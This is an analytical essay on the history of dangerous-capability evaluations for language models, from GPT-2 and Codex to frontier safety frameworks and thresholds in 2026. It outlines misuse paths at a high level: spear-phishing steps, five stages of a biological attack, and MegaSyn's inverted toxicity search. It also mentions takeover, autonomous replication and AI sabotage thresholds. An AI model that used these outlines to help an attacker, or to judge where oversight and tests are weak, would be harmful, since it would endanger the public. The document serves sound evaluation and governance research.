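OpenAI based its finding about malware on its conclusion that Codex was no more efficient or effective for attackers than conventional tools. A possible exception was malware that keeps changing its form to escape detection, which a more capable model might make easier to produce.

This design was very close to a catastrophic capability test because it compared the model with existing tools. But no attackers or novices took part, so it did not compare people who had Codex with people who did not. The researchers also answered the four questions in words and gave no scores. They did plot how often Codex models of different sizes chose clearly insecure encryption settings, but that measured flaws in Codex's own code rather than how much it helped an attacker. A team that wanted to know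 in 2022 whether a newer model was twice as good at finding weaknesses would have had no earlier score to compare it with.

Five of the Codex researchers later developed a broader method, described in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). They took it from the engineering of safety-critical systems. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the conditions that could lead to harm, then judge how likely and how severe each harm would be. This is difficult for a language model because its ways of failing are poorly understood, so the researchers started by evaluating what the model could do.

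Existing tests of programming mostly asked whether a short program was correct. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how complicated a request could become before Codex failed. They found that:

- Codex could often keep track of two or three related variables, but struggled with four or more
- it produced no correct solutions to problems in which several processes run at once and have to coordinate
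- it did best when a request fitted into a single function or module, and struggled to plan a program across several
- changing one important word in a request was often enough to turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

These results support the argument from weakness. A model that loses track of four variables will not plan and carry out an intrusion into a power grid, and the failures across several modules are what one would expect from a model with a short time horizon. As in the later tests for catastrophic capabilities, the measurement of ability came before the judgement of risk. But the abilities measured were those of a good programmer rather than steps in an attack, and a human expert had to interpret each output, which would have made the evaluation slow to repeat on every new model.

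OpenAI's security tests found little because the models were weak. But OpenAI expected the results to change with more powerful models, so this weakness does not explain why no regular series of such tests followed.

### What a negative result is worth

The argument for waiting assumes that people know a model is weak. They hardly needed a test to see this in GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. But they knew that GPT-3 was weak at chemistry and Codex at finding software vulnerabilities because someone had measured those abilities.

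A negative result is also useful later. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of some dangerous skill in 2023, after earlier models scored 5% in 2021 and 12% in 2022. The developer then has good reason to expect the next model to be more dangerous. Without the earlier scores, the developer couldn't tell how quickly the skill was improving. This is a reason to test even models that will probably fail, as ARC Evals later did.

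Many failures, however, are useless as baselines, because a test can show a trend only if some of its items are easy enough for a weak model to pass. On METR's tasks of a minute or more, GPT-3's replacement scored zero and GPT-2 presumably would have too, although the replacement's time horizon was nearly four times as long as GPT-2's. A laboratory trial in 2020 would have been expensive and would almost certainly have produced a zero, and the next trial might have produced another even though the models were improving rapidly.

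Early results can mislead in both directions, which is a stronger objection to early testing than its cost. OpenAI found that Codex did not make malware much easier to write and limited that finding to the models it had tested, but readers may apply it to later models. An alarming result that comes too soon can also do damage, because people who hear a warning and see nothing happen will be less inclined to listen to the next one. The few people who could run such tests were also needed to work on misuse that already existed, such as medical spam.

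Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, gave this view some support in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He reviewed the misuses that OpenAI had listed in February 2019 and found that all of them had happened, but mostly much later and with far better models. They had also mattered less than OpenAI expected, at least by 2024. The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

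Clark traced part of the error to OpenAI asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when very few organisations had OpenAI's skills and resources. The misuses spread only when companies built interfaces simple enough for anybody to use. Clark also suspected that holding back GPT-2 encouraged others to build and release similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. Holding it back could not have worked for long anyway, because training a model like GPT-2 went from costing about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 five years later, by Clark's rough estimate.

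Clark concluded that people have a poor record of forecasting the timing, scale and severity of misuse, which makes it hard to use such forecasts to justify policies that restrict people now.

This is a good argument against acting on forecasts, but not against testing. Clark regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its claims. For example, it had warned of online impersonation without running an experiment on it, whereas the comparison of machine-written and real news articles had given the discussion some basis in fact. Of the 2019 proposals, Clark remained most confident in the one for governments to monitor what AI systems can do.

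People also make the opposite error and expect capabilities to arrive later than they do. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecasts for software much too conservative, because METR had already put the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, but it used a harder set of tasks, so the result does not show how far off the forecast was.

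A plan to start testing just before models become dangerous depends on predicting when that will happen, and nobody has shown that they can. Some informed people were years too early in 2019, and some felt overtaken within weeks in 2026. Starting early is safer, provided that the tests are cheap.

GPT-2 was too weak to justify a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. But some tests need much less work. Each of METR's 66 short tasks takes a skilled person half a minute at most, and OpenAI's security tests of Codex fitted into a few pages. In 2020, a developer could have asked each new model a few hundred technical questions, from very easy to very hard, and run a laboratory trial only once a model did well on them. GPT-3's weakness would not have prevented this, but the developer would have needed some idea of which questions were relevant to a catastrophe.

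## Whether anyone had described a path to catastrophe

According to the second explanation for the delay, a developer could not have known which few hundred technical questions to ask GPT-3, because nobody had worked out how a language model might contribute to a catastrophe. A model could know a great deal of chemistry, for example, and still be no use to a poisoner whose main difficulty was not the chemistry.

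People had worried about AI and catastrophe for years before GPT-2, so the explanation has to be about something more specific than worry. It helps to separate three things:

- A general fear, for example that AI could cause destruction on a scale never seen before.
- A named harm, for example that criminals could use AI to black out a country's power grid.
- A path. The criminals break into a company that writes software for the grid, find a weakness in that software, and use it to reach the control systems. They have people for every step except finding the weakness, and that is where the model would help.

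A path to catastrophe here means a threat model with at least one step that testers can measure on a language model. Someone who has the path can start testing, for example by planting 50 weaknesses in a program and counting how many the model finds. The general fear doesn't narrow the subject of the test at all. The named harm narrows it to computer security, but leaves open whether to test phishing, programming or knowledge of electrical engineering.

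The general fear of an AI catastrophe already existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and destroy them. The book outlines a takeover in stages, but the decisive stages begin only after a machine has become better than its makers at designing AI. That gave nobody a reason to test early language models, whose text became incoherent after a page.

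### The scenarios of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had much closer ties to the people who would soon study GPT-2. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who both later worked on OpenAI's publications about GPT-2. It covered only deliberate attacks, which left out accidents and anything a system might do in pursuit of its own goals. It was also limited to AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Those five years ended in February 2023, a month before OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4.

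The authors divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones and illustrated them with four short stories.

| Domain | What happens | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | An advert for a model train set, tailored to the administrator of a security robot, leads her to open an infected brochure | Criminals steal her password and can sell control of the robot |
| Digital | Criminals use AI to find software weaknesses and spread ransomware called WannaLaugh | Hundreds of millions of infected devices; tens of millions of people pay €300 each |
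| Physical | A cleaning robot with a hidden bomb slips into a ministry and recognises the finance minister | One death and several injuries |
| Political | A prediction system flags a man who has been ranting online and buying materials for a protest | Police detain him at work |

None of the four is a mass-casualty event. WannaLaugh comes closest to a catastrophe, but only its financial damage could make it one. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million people, the ransoms total €6 billion to €27 billion. Shevlane and colleagues later described extreme risks as causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To reach that scale, most of the damage would have to come from ruined devices and lost business. The story includes millions of ruined devices, but the outages affect only "non critical" systems such as heating and lighting.

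Brundage and colleagues described worse dangers outside the stories. An attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons could turn the weapons on civilians or on their own side. They also mentioned swarms of thousands of tiny drones and attacks on facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction. They thought attacks on these facilities were the least likely of all, because the organisations with most to lose would be the first to adopt good defences. In the conclusion, they warned that advanced systems might one day inflict "unprecedented types and scales of damage" on behalf of whoever gave them their goals.

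So by 2018 people had named specific harms as well as voicing a general fear. The report didn't explain how an attacker would get into a weapons facility or which part of the job AI would do. It discussed chemical and biological weapons mainly as a precedent, because governments had long experience of controlling research with both peaceful and military uses, and the authors wanted AI researchers to learn from it.

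Brundage and colleagues also described the general idea behind uplift. They expected AI to increase the number of people who could carry out a given attack, and listed "endowing low-skill individuals with previously high-skill attack capabilities" among the physical threats. Their example was a self-aiming long-range rifle, rather than the novice in a laboratory that a modern reader might expect.

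The report did describe a path for one kind of attack, spear phishing, in which the attacker sends a deceptive message written for a particular victim. Brundage and colleagues broke it down into finding a valuable target, researching their social and professional contacts, and writing a message they will believe. They explained that skilled labour made this expensive, so attackers had to choose between sending a few good messages and many bad ones, and that AI could remove this trade-off. At least one step was measurable, because researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and recorded how often people clicked on the links.

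Spear phishing and disinformation had thus been described in much more detail by 2018 than any route to mass casualties, and they were what OpenAI worried about in 2019. This fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it, because GPT-2 wrote prose, and anyone who looked at it would have thought of deceptive prose even without the earlier report.

### The surveys of 2021

Three years later, two large surveys set out the risks of language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, says in its abstract that researchers lacked a clear understanding of what these models "are even capable of". That is a good reason to run tests, but it also makes a threat model hard to write, since the last part of a threat model is what the AI would add.

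The other survey came from DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks, each with a short invented exchange between a user and a model. They worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, so it is a fair record of what a well-informed group was thinking about soon after GPT-3. They listed four malicious uses:

- cheaper and more effective disinformation
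- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation
- computer code for cyberattacks or weapons
- illegitimate surveillance and censorship

They marked all four as "anticipated" rather than "observed". The weapons in the third item are autonomous ones, whose software a model might help write. The chapter on malicious uses doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons.

In the invented exchange about cyberattacks, a user asks for a program to break into the systems of the Panama Canal Authority, and the model supplies code that works or nearly works. The example names a harm that could be very expensive, but it doesn't describe a path to that harm. It leaves out how the attacker would get the program into the network, what the program would change there, and why a person able to do all that would need help with the code. Weidinger and colleagues cited two pieces of evidence. One was the Codex paper's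 suggestion that such tools could make it cheaper to produce malware that changes its own code. The other was an experiment on believable text rather than attack code, in which GPT-2 wrote false reports of cyber threats that fooled security analysts.

In another chapter, Weidinger and colleagues used Bostrom's term "information hazard" for the danger that true information may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Instructions for making a weapon would clearly fit this definition, but their examples were tax avoidance, trade secrets, distressing medical diagnoses, bribable politicians, a security flaw at NASA and military strategy.

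One reason was that Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on abilities "several years in the future", along with anything that required superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. This was reasonable for a survey meant to guide immediate work, and they warned that they had probably missed risks that only time would reveal. But the survey dealt with roughly the models of the day, while Bostrom's readers were thinking about machines far beyond human ability. That left out the case of somebody trying to kill a lot of people with a model somewhat better than GPT-3.

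The gap was narrower in cybersecurity. OpenAI's security tests of Codex already covered several steps in a real attack, but they did not include an account of how those steps would combine to cause a disaster.

Specialists in biological and chemical weapons were also paying attention to AI. Since before GPT-3, a Swiss government laboratory had been bringing scientists and disarmament experts together every two years to look for new technologies that could affect the weapons treaties. Some of these specialists may have worked out a path to catastrophe involving language models and kept it secret, since a responsible person would not publish a detailed plan for mass murder. But that would have helped OpenAI's testers only if somebody had shared it with them, and the published work on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Codex contains no sign that anyone did.

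### MegaSyn

The same Swiss laboratory provided the best evidence of what happens when somebody does raise the subject. Spiez Laboratory is Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 2020 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, to its 2021 conference to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused.

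The company's scientists said they had never considered the question, although they had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. They saw themselves as using computers to improve health, and they didn't handle dangerous materials.

Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, soon thought of a test. Their program MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them by their predicted effects, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. For the test, they had it look for toxic molecules instead.

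They ran the program overnight on a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. By checking public databases, the researchers found that some were known chemical weapons, though these had not been in the program's training data. Many others were new, and the program predicted that some would be more toxic than the known ones. Urbina found it surreal that the work felt no different from an ordinary search for drugs.

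Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules or checked whether they could be made. Their toxicity was only a statistical model's prediction. The list included known weapons, which suggests that the predictions were sometimes right, but this is weak evidence of how many of the new molecules would have been dangerous. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already gone too far, and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything on it.

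They presented the work in Switzerland, published a short commentary in 2022 and briefed the White House science office. Among other safeguards, they proposed that developers control access to such programs. They cited GPT-3 as an example, because OpenAI had at first kept a waiting list and still monitored how people used it. OpenAI had published no test of whether GPT-3 could help someone make a chemical weapon, while Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had run a test related to chemical weapons and only then begun to think about controls.

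### The reply that design was not the bottleneck

The commentary alarmed a lot of people and annoyed some specialists. In his blog post *A different shade of grey* (2022), Chris von Csefalvay agreed that drug design software was open to misuse, but thought this had been obvious to everyone in the field for years, because a program that can select against toxicity can also select for it.

Von Csefalvay thought the main obstacles came after the design stage. Software of this kind couldn't reliably judge whether anyone could produce a molecule in quantity at a reasonable cost, and many promising drugs fail at that point. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements unrelated to how poisonous it is. There was little demand for new designs in any case, because existing chemical weapons are lethal enough. Von Csefalvay conceded that certain kinds of new agent would interest an attacker, but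 argued that the software of the time didn't help to find them. He thought the publicity would probably lead to regulation that delayed medical research without making anyone safer.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, similarly told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

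Whether Fertig is right depends on how long design takes compared with the rest of a weapons programme. If a programme spends one month on design and five years on production, software that finishes the design in six hours saves less than 2% of the time. The software would matter more if a new design also made production easier, but MegaSyn did not search for such designs.

The critics are persuasive on the danger of this particular program. They also point to a weakness in the test. A count of high-scoring molecules, like the credibility scores for GPT-2's news stories, doesn't show how much closer an attacker has come to doing harm, however frightening the subject. Urbina and Ekins also didn't compare MegaSyn with what a chemist could already do without it.

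### How much of a path a test needs

MegaSyn still weakens the explanation that testing had to wait until someone described a path to catastrophe. Spiez Laboratory's invitation gave two people a harm to consider, an audience that cared about it and a deadline. They then thought of a step towards that harm and measured it on an old computer, with no special funding and a program much narrower than GPT-3. They could presumably have done something similar two years earlier if the laboratory had invited them then.

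The researchers who tested MegaSyn had one advantage over OpenAI. MegaSyn only designs molecules, so once somebody had named chemical weapons, there was only one step to try it on. GPT-3 could attempt almost anything that involves text. Someone worried about chemical weapons could have asked it about planning, buying equipment, laboratory faults or chemistry itself, and would have needed to know where attackers get stuck. Knowing the path to catastrophe therefore matters more when testing a general-purpose model, and finding that path requires expertise in weapons rather than language models.

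OpenAI's later work shows what such people can contribute. In January 2024, as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it assesses severe risks, OpenAI described a study that divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages:

1. ideation, or settling on a plan
2. acquisition, or getting hold of what the plan requires
3. magnification, or producing enough of it
4. formulation, or putting it into a usable form
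5. release

A hundred people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, worked on tasks from these stages. Some had the internet and GPT-4, and others had only the internet. The people with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Dividing the work into stages makes it possible to say exactly what a bottleneck is. An attacker succeeds only by getting through every stage, so the chance of success is

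P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of getting through that stage after completing the ones before it. Suppose the five chances for some attacker are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. These numbers are invented. Multiplied together they give 0.0045, or about 1 in 220. A model that makes the first stage certain to succeed raises this only to 0.005. A model that raises the third stage from 0.1 to 0.3 triples it to 0.0135.

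Help with a single stage cannot multiply the total by more than 1/p. The limit is 1.1 for the first stage in this example and 10 for the third. The critics of MegaSyn were in effect saying that p for design was already close to 1. The stages in OpenAI's study are for biology, but the same arithmetic applies to any weapon.

It also helps explain why Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial. A test of general biological knowledge would have been far cheaper, but a novice who can look up the answers may already have a high chance of completing the stages that depend on that knowledge.

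Still, nobody has measured these probabilities for real attackers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) examined several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found too little research to establish how much risk openly available models added beyond that of existing technology. It also found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions. Listing the stages makes such disagreements easier to see but doesn't settle them.

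Published descriptions of paths to catastrophe also remain sketchy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks, which includes modelling how a risk turns into harm, was 16%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have reached only 47%. Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers not already on their lists.

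These are demanding standards for a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies had published rather than what they did internally. But a rough path is evidently enough to begin testing, since developers have been testing for biological and cyber risks for several years using paths that, at least in public, are far from complete.

The published record supports the claim that nobody had described how a language model might help to cause mass casualties. This is a weak explanation for the delay by itself, because the right specialist could have drafted a rough description in a few days in 2019. Writing down the five stages of a biological attack requires some knowledge of past weapons programmes but no knowledge of language models. However, the specialist could not have told OpenAI how well a model would have to do at any of the stages before OpenAI should change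 its plans.

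## Thresholds: what result would have changed a decision

A threat model gives testers something to measure, and a threshold commits somebody to act on the result. Suppose two developers are worried about the same attack on a power grid, and each plants 50 weaknesses in a program for its model to find. Both models find 20. One developer had decided in advance to add new safeguards before releasing any model that found 15 or more, so it delays the release. The other set no threshold, so its managers can release the model without breaking any rule.

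A developer can also have a threshold without a threat model. It might promise never to release a model that seriously endangers the public, but if it has no idea how a model could do that, no test result will ever lead it to withhold one.

### OpenAI's factors for releasing GPT-2

When OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019, it listed the factors it had considered but gave no threshold for any of them. The right-hand column of this table contains invented examples of what those thresholds could have looked like.

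| Factor | A level OpenAI could have attached |
|---|---|
| How easily various users can get coherent text from each model size | A novice gets a usable article within three tries |
| How much humans have to do in producing the text | Nine articles in ten need no selection or editing |
| Whether and when others will build and publish a similar model | Two other groups have published one |
| Evidence of use in the wild, and experts' inferences about hidden use | One confirmed disinformation campaign |
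| Proofs of concept, such as a generator of fake reviews | Shoppers cannot tell the fake reviews from real ones |
| Demand for the model for beneficial purposes | Hard to define |
| The views of stakeholders and experts | A named panel votes against release |

OpenAI also gave the factors no weights, although they could conflict. The fake reviews were a reason to withhold a model, while replication by others was a reason to release it, however dangerous its text, because withholding a model achieves little once other people have it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In May, OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of the factors and promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" later in the year.

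The August update came closer to a conditional promise. OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but thought a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could plausibly change the plan. It did not describe what finding would be bad enough to stop the release, so the partners did not know what they would have to show.

OpenAI did give one figure that August, estimating that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to work. Suppose a website has a million posts, 1,000 of them written by GPT-2. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and GPT-2 posts would catch 950 of the GPT-2 posts but wrongly flag 49,950 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 999 GPT-2 posts and wrongly flag 999 human ones.

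In November, OpenAI published the full model although its detector was only about 95% accurate, and one reason it gave for publishing was to improve detection research. The 99.9% figure was a target for people building detectors, and missing it had no effect on the release.

### Whether the small gain in credibility was a threshold

One result did influence the November decision. Readers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only 0.19 points above the next largest model, and OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it "more inclined" to release the full model. OpenAI may have had an unstated threshold, and a score of 8 might have made it wait.

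The August release is evidence against this. The first Cornell experiment had found a clearer difference between the 355-million and 774-million versions, but OpenAI released the 774-million version in the same announcement where it cited that research as a reason for more caution. In November, OpenAI said it was continuing with its original plan so that other developers would have a complete staged release to study. The credibility result probably made OpenAI more comfortable with a plan it already had.

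A limit on the size of each step would have been a poor threshold because it would not have limited the total increase. If OpenAI had released 16 more models, each 0.19 points more credible than the last, no step would have been larger than the one it accepted in 2019, but the score would have risen to 6.91 + 16 × 0.19 = 9.95.

There was still good reason to look at the difference, because the 774-million-parameter version was already public and withholding the full model could prevent only the additional harm. Developers now make a similar argument about competitors' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this marginal risk analysis. If such an argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI had no comparable procedure in 2019.

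Some of the people involved in the early misuse studies soon noticed that thresholds were missing. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage, Clark and Ganguli summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (February 2021). Their questions for future research included which tests would qualify a model like GPT-3 as "safe or unsafe for use in particular contexts", and how much money and skill it would take to misuse a language model, compared with other ways of achieving the same goal.

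Together, these questions cover most of what a catastrophic capability test needs, which is a comparison with existing tools and a result that settles what the developer may do. But the examples in the report by Tamkin and colleagues were about content. One was whether to worry more about companies producing cheap spam or states producing persuasive disinformation. The "particular contexts" were probably uses such as a suicide hotline, which Tamkin and colleagues mentioned as an especially difficult case. The participants thought developers might have a lead of only six to nine months before others could reproduce their models, and they felt an urgency about finding answers. Almost three years passed before a developer published a policy built around such thresholds.

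### How an if-then commitment works

That policy was the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It relied on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before training the model further or releasing it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds was for autonomous replication and adaptation, which means that a model can spread copies of itself and cope with obstacles. The commitment worked roughly like this:

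1. Anthropic tests its models whenever their effective computing power has grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.
2. The tests include tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic has to meet a stricter standard of security and safeguards called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3.
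4. If Anthropic cannot meet the standard yet, it does not continue training or deploying the model.

A model can cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, so the tests have to give a warning before it does. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in computing power. If a test shows that a model would need at least six times as much computing power to become dangerous, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, the model would still need a further increase of at least 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) to become dangerous.

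When Anthropic reviewed its first year in October 2024, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as having the model reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had no techniques that could predict such a buffer with confidence. It also decided that autonomy at the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 after all, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation.

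OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion, taking the model's safeguards into account. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below in every area, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. According to the definition quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model was critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

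The Cornell researchers had a score but no threshold for it. Four years after their credibility surveys, OpenAI had a threshold for roughly the danger they were studying, but it would have been hard to apply. There was no obvious way to measure whether a model had reached it, since nobody can ethically try to persuade a sample of people to ruin themselves.

Both companies have since changed their policies a good deal. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion because OpenAI did not think it met the new definition of severe harm. The remaining areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI can now release a model with a high rating, but only if sufficient safeguards are in place first. The new version did not yet specify what OpenAI would do about a critical rating, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*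 pointed out.

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them alone, because if one careful company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if they have all shown that they can contain the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The new policy also replaces fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

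### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On the surface, this resembles the GPT-2 decision, in which a developer was also worried by its model, withheld it from the public and shared it with selected outsiders.

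The evidence was much better in 2026 than in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The announcement included samples of text, scores on standard language tests and a list of things somebody might do with the model, but no measurement of how well GPT-2 could do any of them. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought it a sensible precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, but neither side had a test result to support its view.

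Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *Overview* of the system card reports that the model solved every problem in Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Both test steps in an actual attack. The scores do not by themselves show how much damage an attacker could do, and a perfect score does not show how far the model's abilities exceed what the test measures. But a critic of the restriction would have had to explain why those abilities were harmless.

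According to Bowne-Anderson, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The policy's July 2026 version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage important work and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic made a judgement based on its test results, as OpenAI had done with less evidence.

A company can therefore act cautiously without a threshold if it has good tests and wants to be cautious. The threshold matters more when the company would rather go ahead. Anthropic also has more choices than OpenAI had in 2019. It offered its next model in this line in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI was deciding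 whether to publish GPT-2's parameters, and it could not have taken them back or blocked anyone's requests afterwards.

A decision at OpenAI in August 2026 followed much more directly from a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a critical rating for its coming model, Astra. A model is critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent.

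Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold was not the only cause. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and described stronger safeguards for release.

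### Whether companies can bind themselves

Critics object that these thresholds are vague and that the companies set them for themselves and can revise them. Recent experience strongly supports these objections.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test of the complaint that thresholds are vague, because it includes a number. One way AI could meet it is by helping to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

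METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had met this threshold by 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by METR's calculation the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not met the threshold. METR could not determine whether they had, even with far more access than outsiders usually get.

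The public had even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on 10 November that, based on what it expected from future models, it had now met the threshold.

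Anthropic had also revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. It clarified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The revision may have been proper, and Anthropic openly described the threshold as difficult to define. But a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it is not bound by it in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

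Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. This is a serious problem. People who joined or supported Anthropic because it had promised to stop under certain conditions got a weaker commitment than they had been led to expect.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, defends the change on balance in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies since 2023, and lawmakers have used these policies as a basis for regulation. GovAI thinks whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

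GovAI is right that a promise nobody will keep is worth little, but this is also an argument for having somebody else enforce the promise. A better defence of the companies' thresholds is that they give critics something specific to dispute. Because Anthropic had published a threshold, METR could argue that the company had plausibly crossed it. Mowshowitz could compare two versions of a policy and object to the changes. In 2019, OpenAI had only a list of factors, which was compatible with any decision, so nobody could have shown that it had released GPT-2 in breach of its own rules.

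### Which came first

Testing began before developers published thresholds, so the lack of thresholds cannot explain the whole delay. OpenAI tested Codex for malware in 2021 with no threshold, and ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude by March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its thresholds.

Testers also seem to need results before they can set a sensible threshold. Anthropic judged that its first threshold for autonomy was too low, and it stopped relying on its prespecified tests because they went out of date so quickly. A threshold for GPT-2 would have been even more arbitrary. OpenAI could have promised in February 2019 to withhold any model with a credibility score above 7, but nobody knew whether a model that scored 7 would do more damage than one that scored 6.

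Once thresholds exist, however, they keep the testing going. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test again every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and it extended the interval to six months. OpenAI's researchers had asked for continued study after Codex, but they had set no level at which a result would matter and no date for a follow-up, so OpenAI would have broken no promise by releasing its next model without repeating the tests.

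## Who did the studies, and what they were rewarded for

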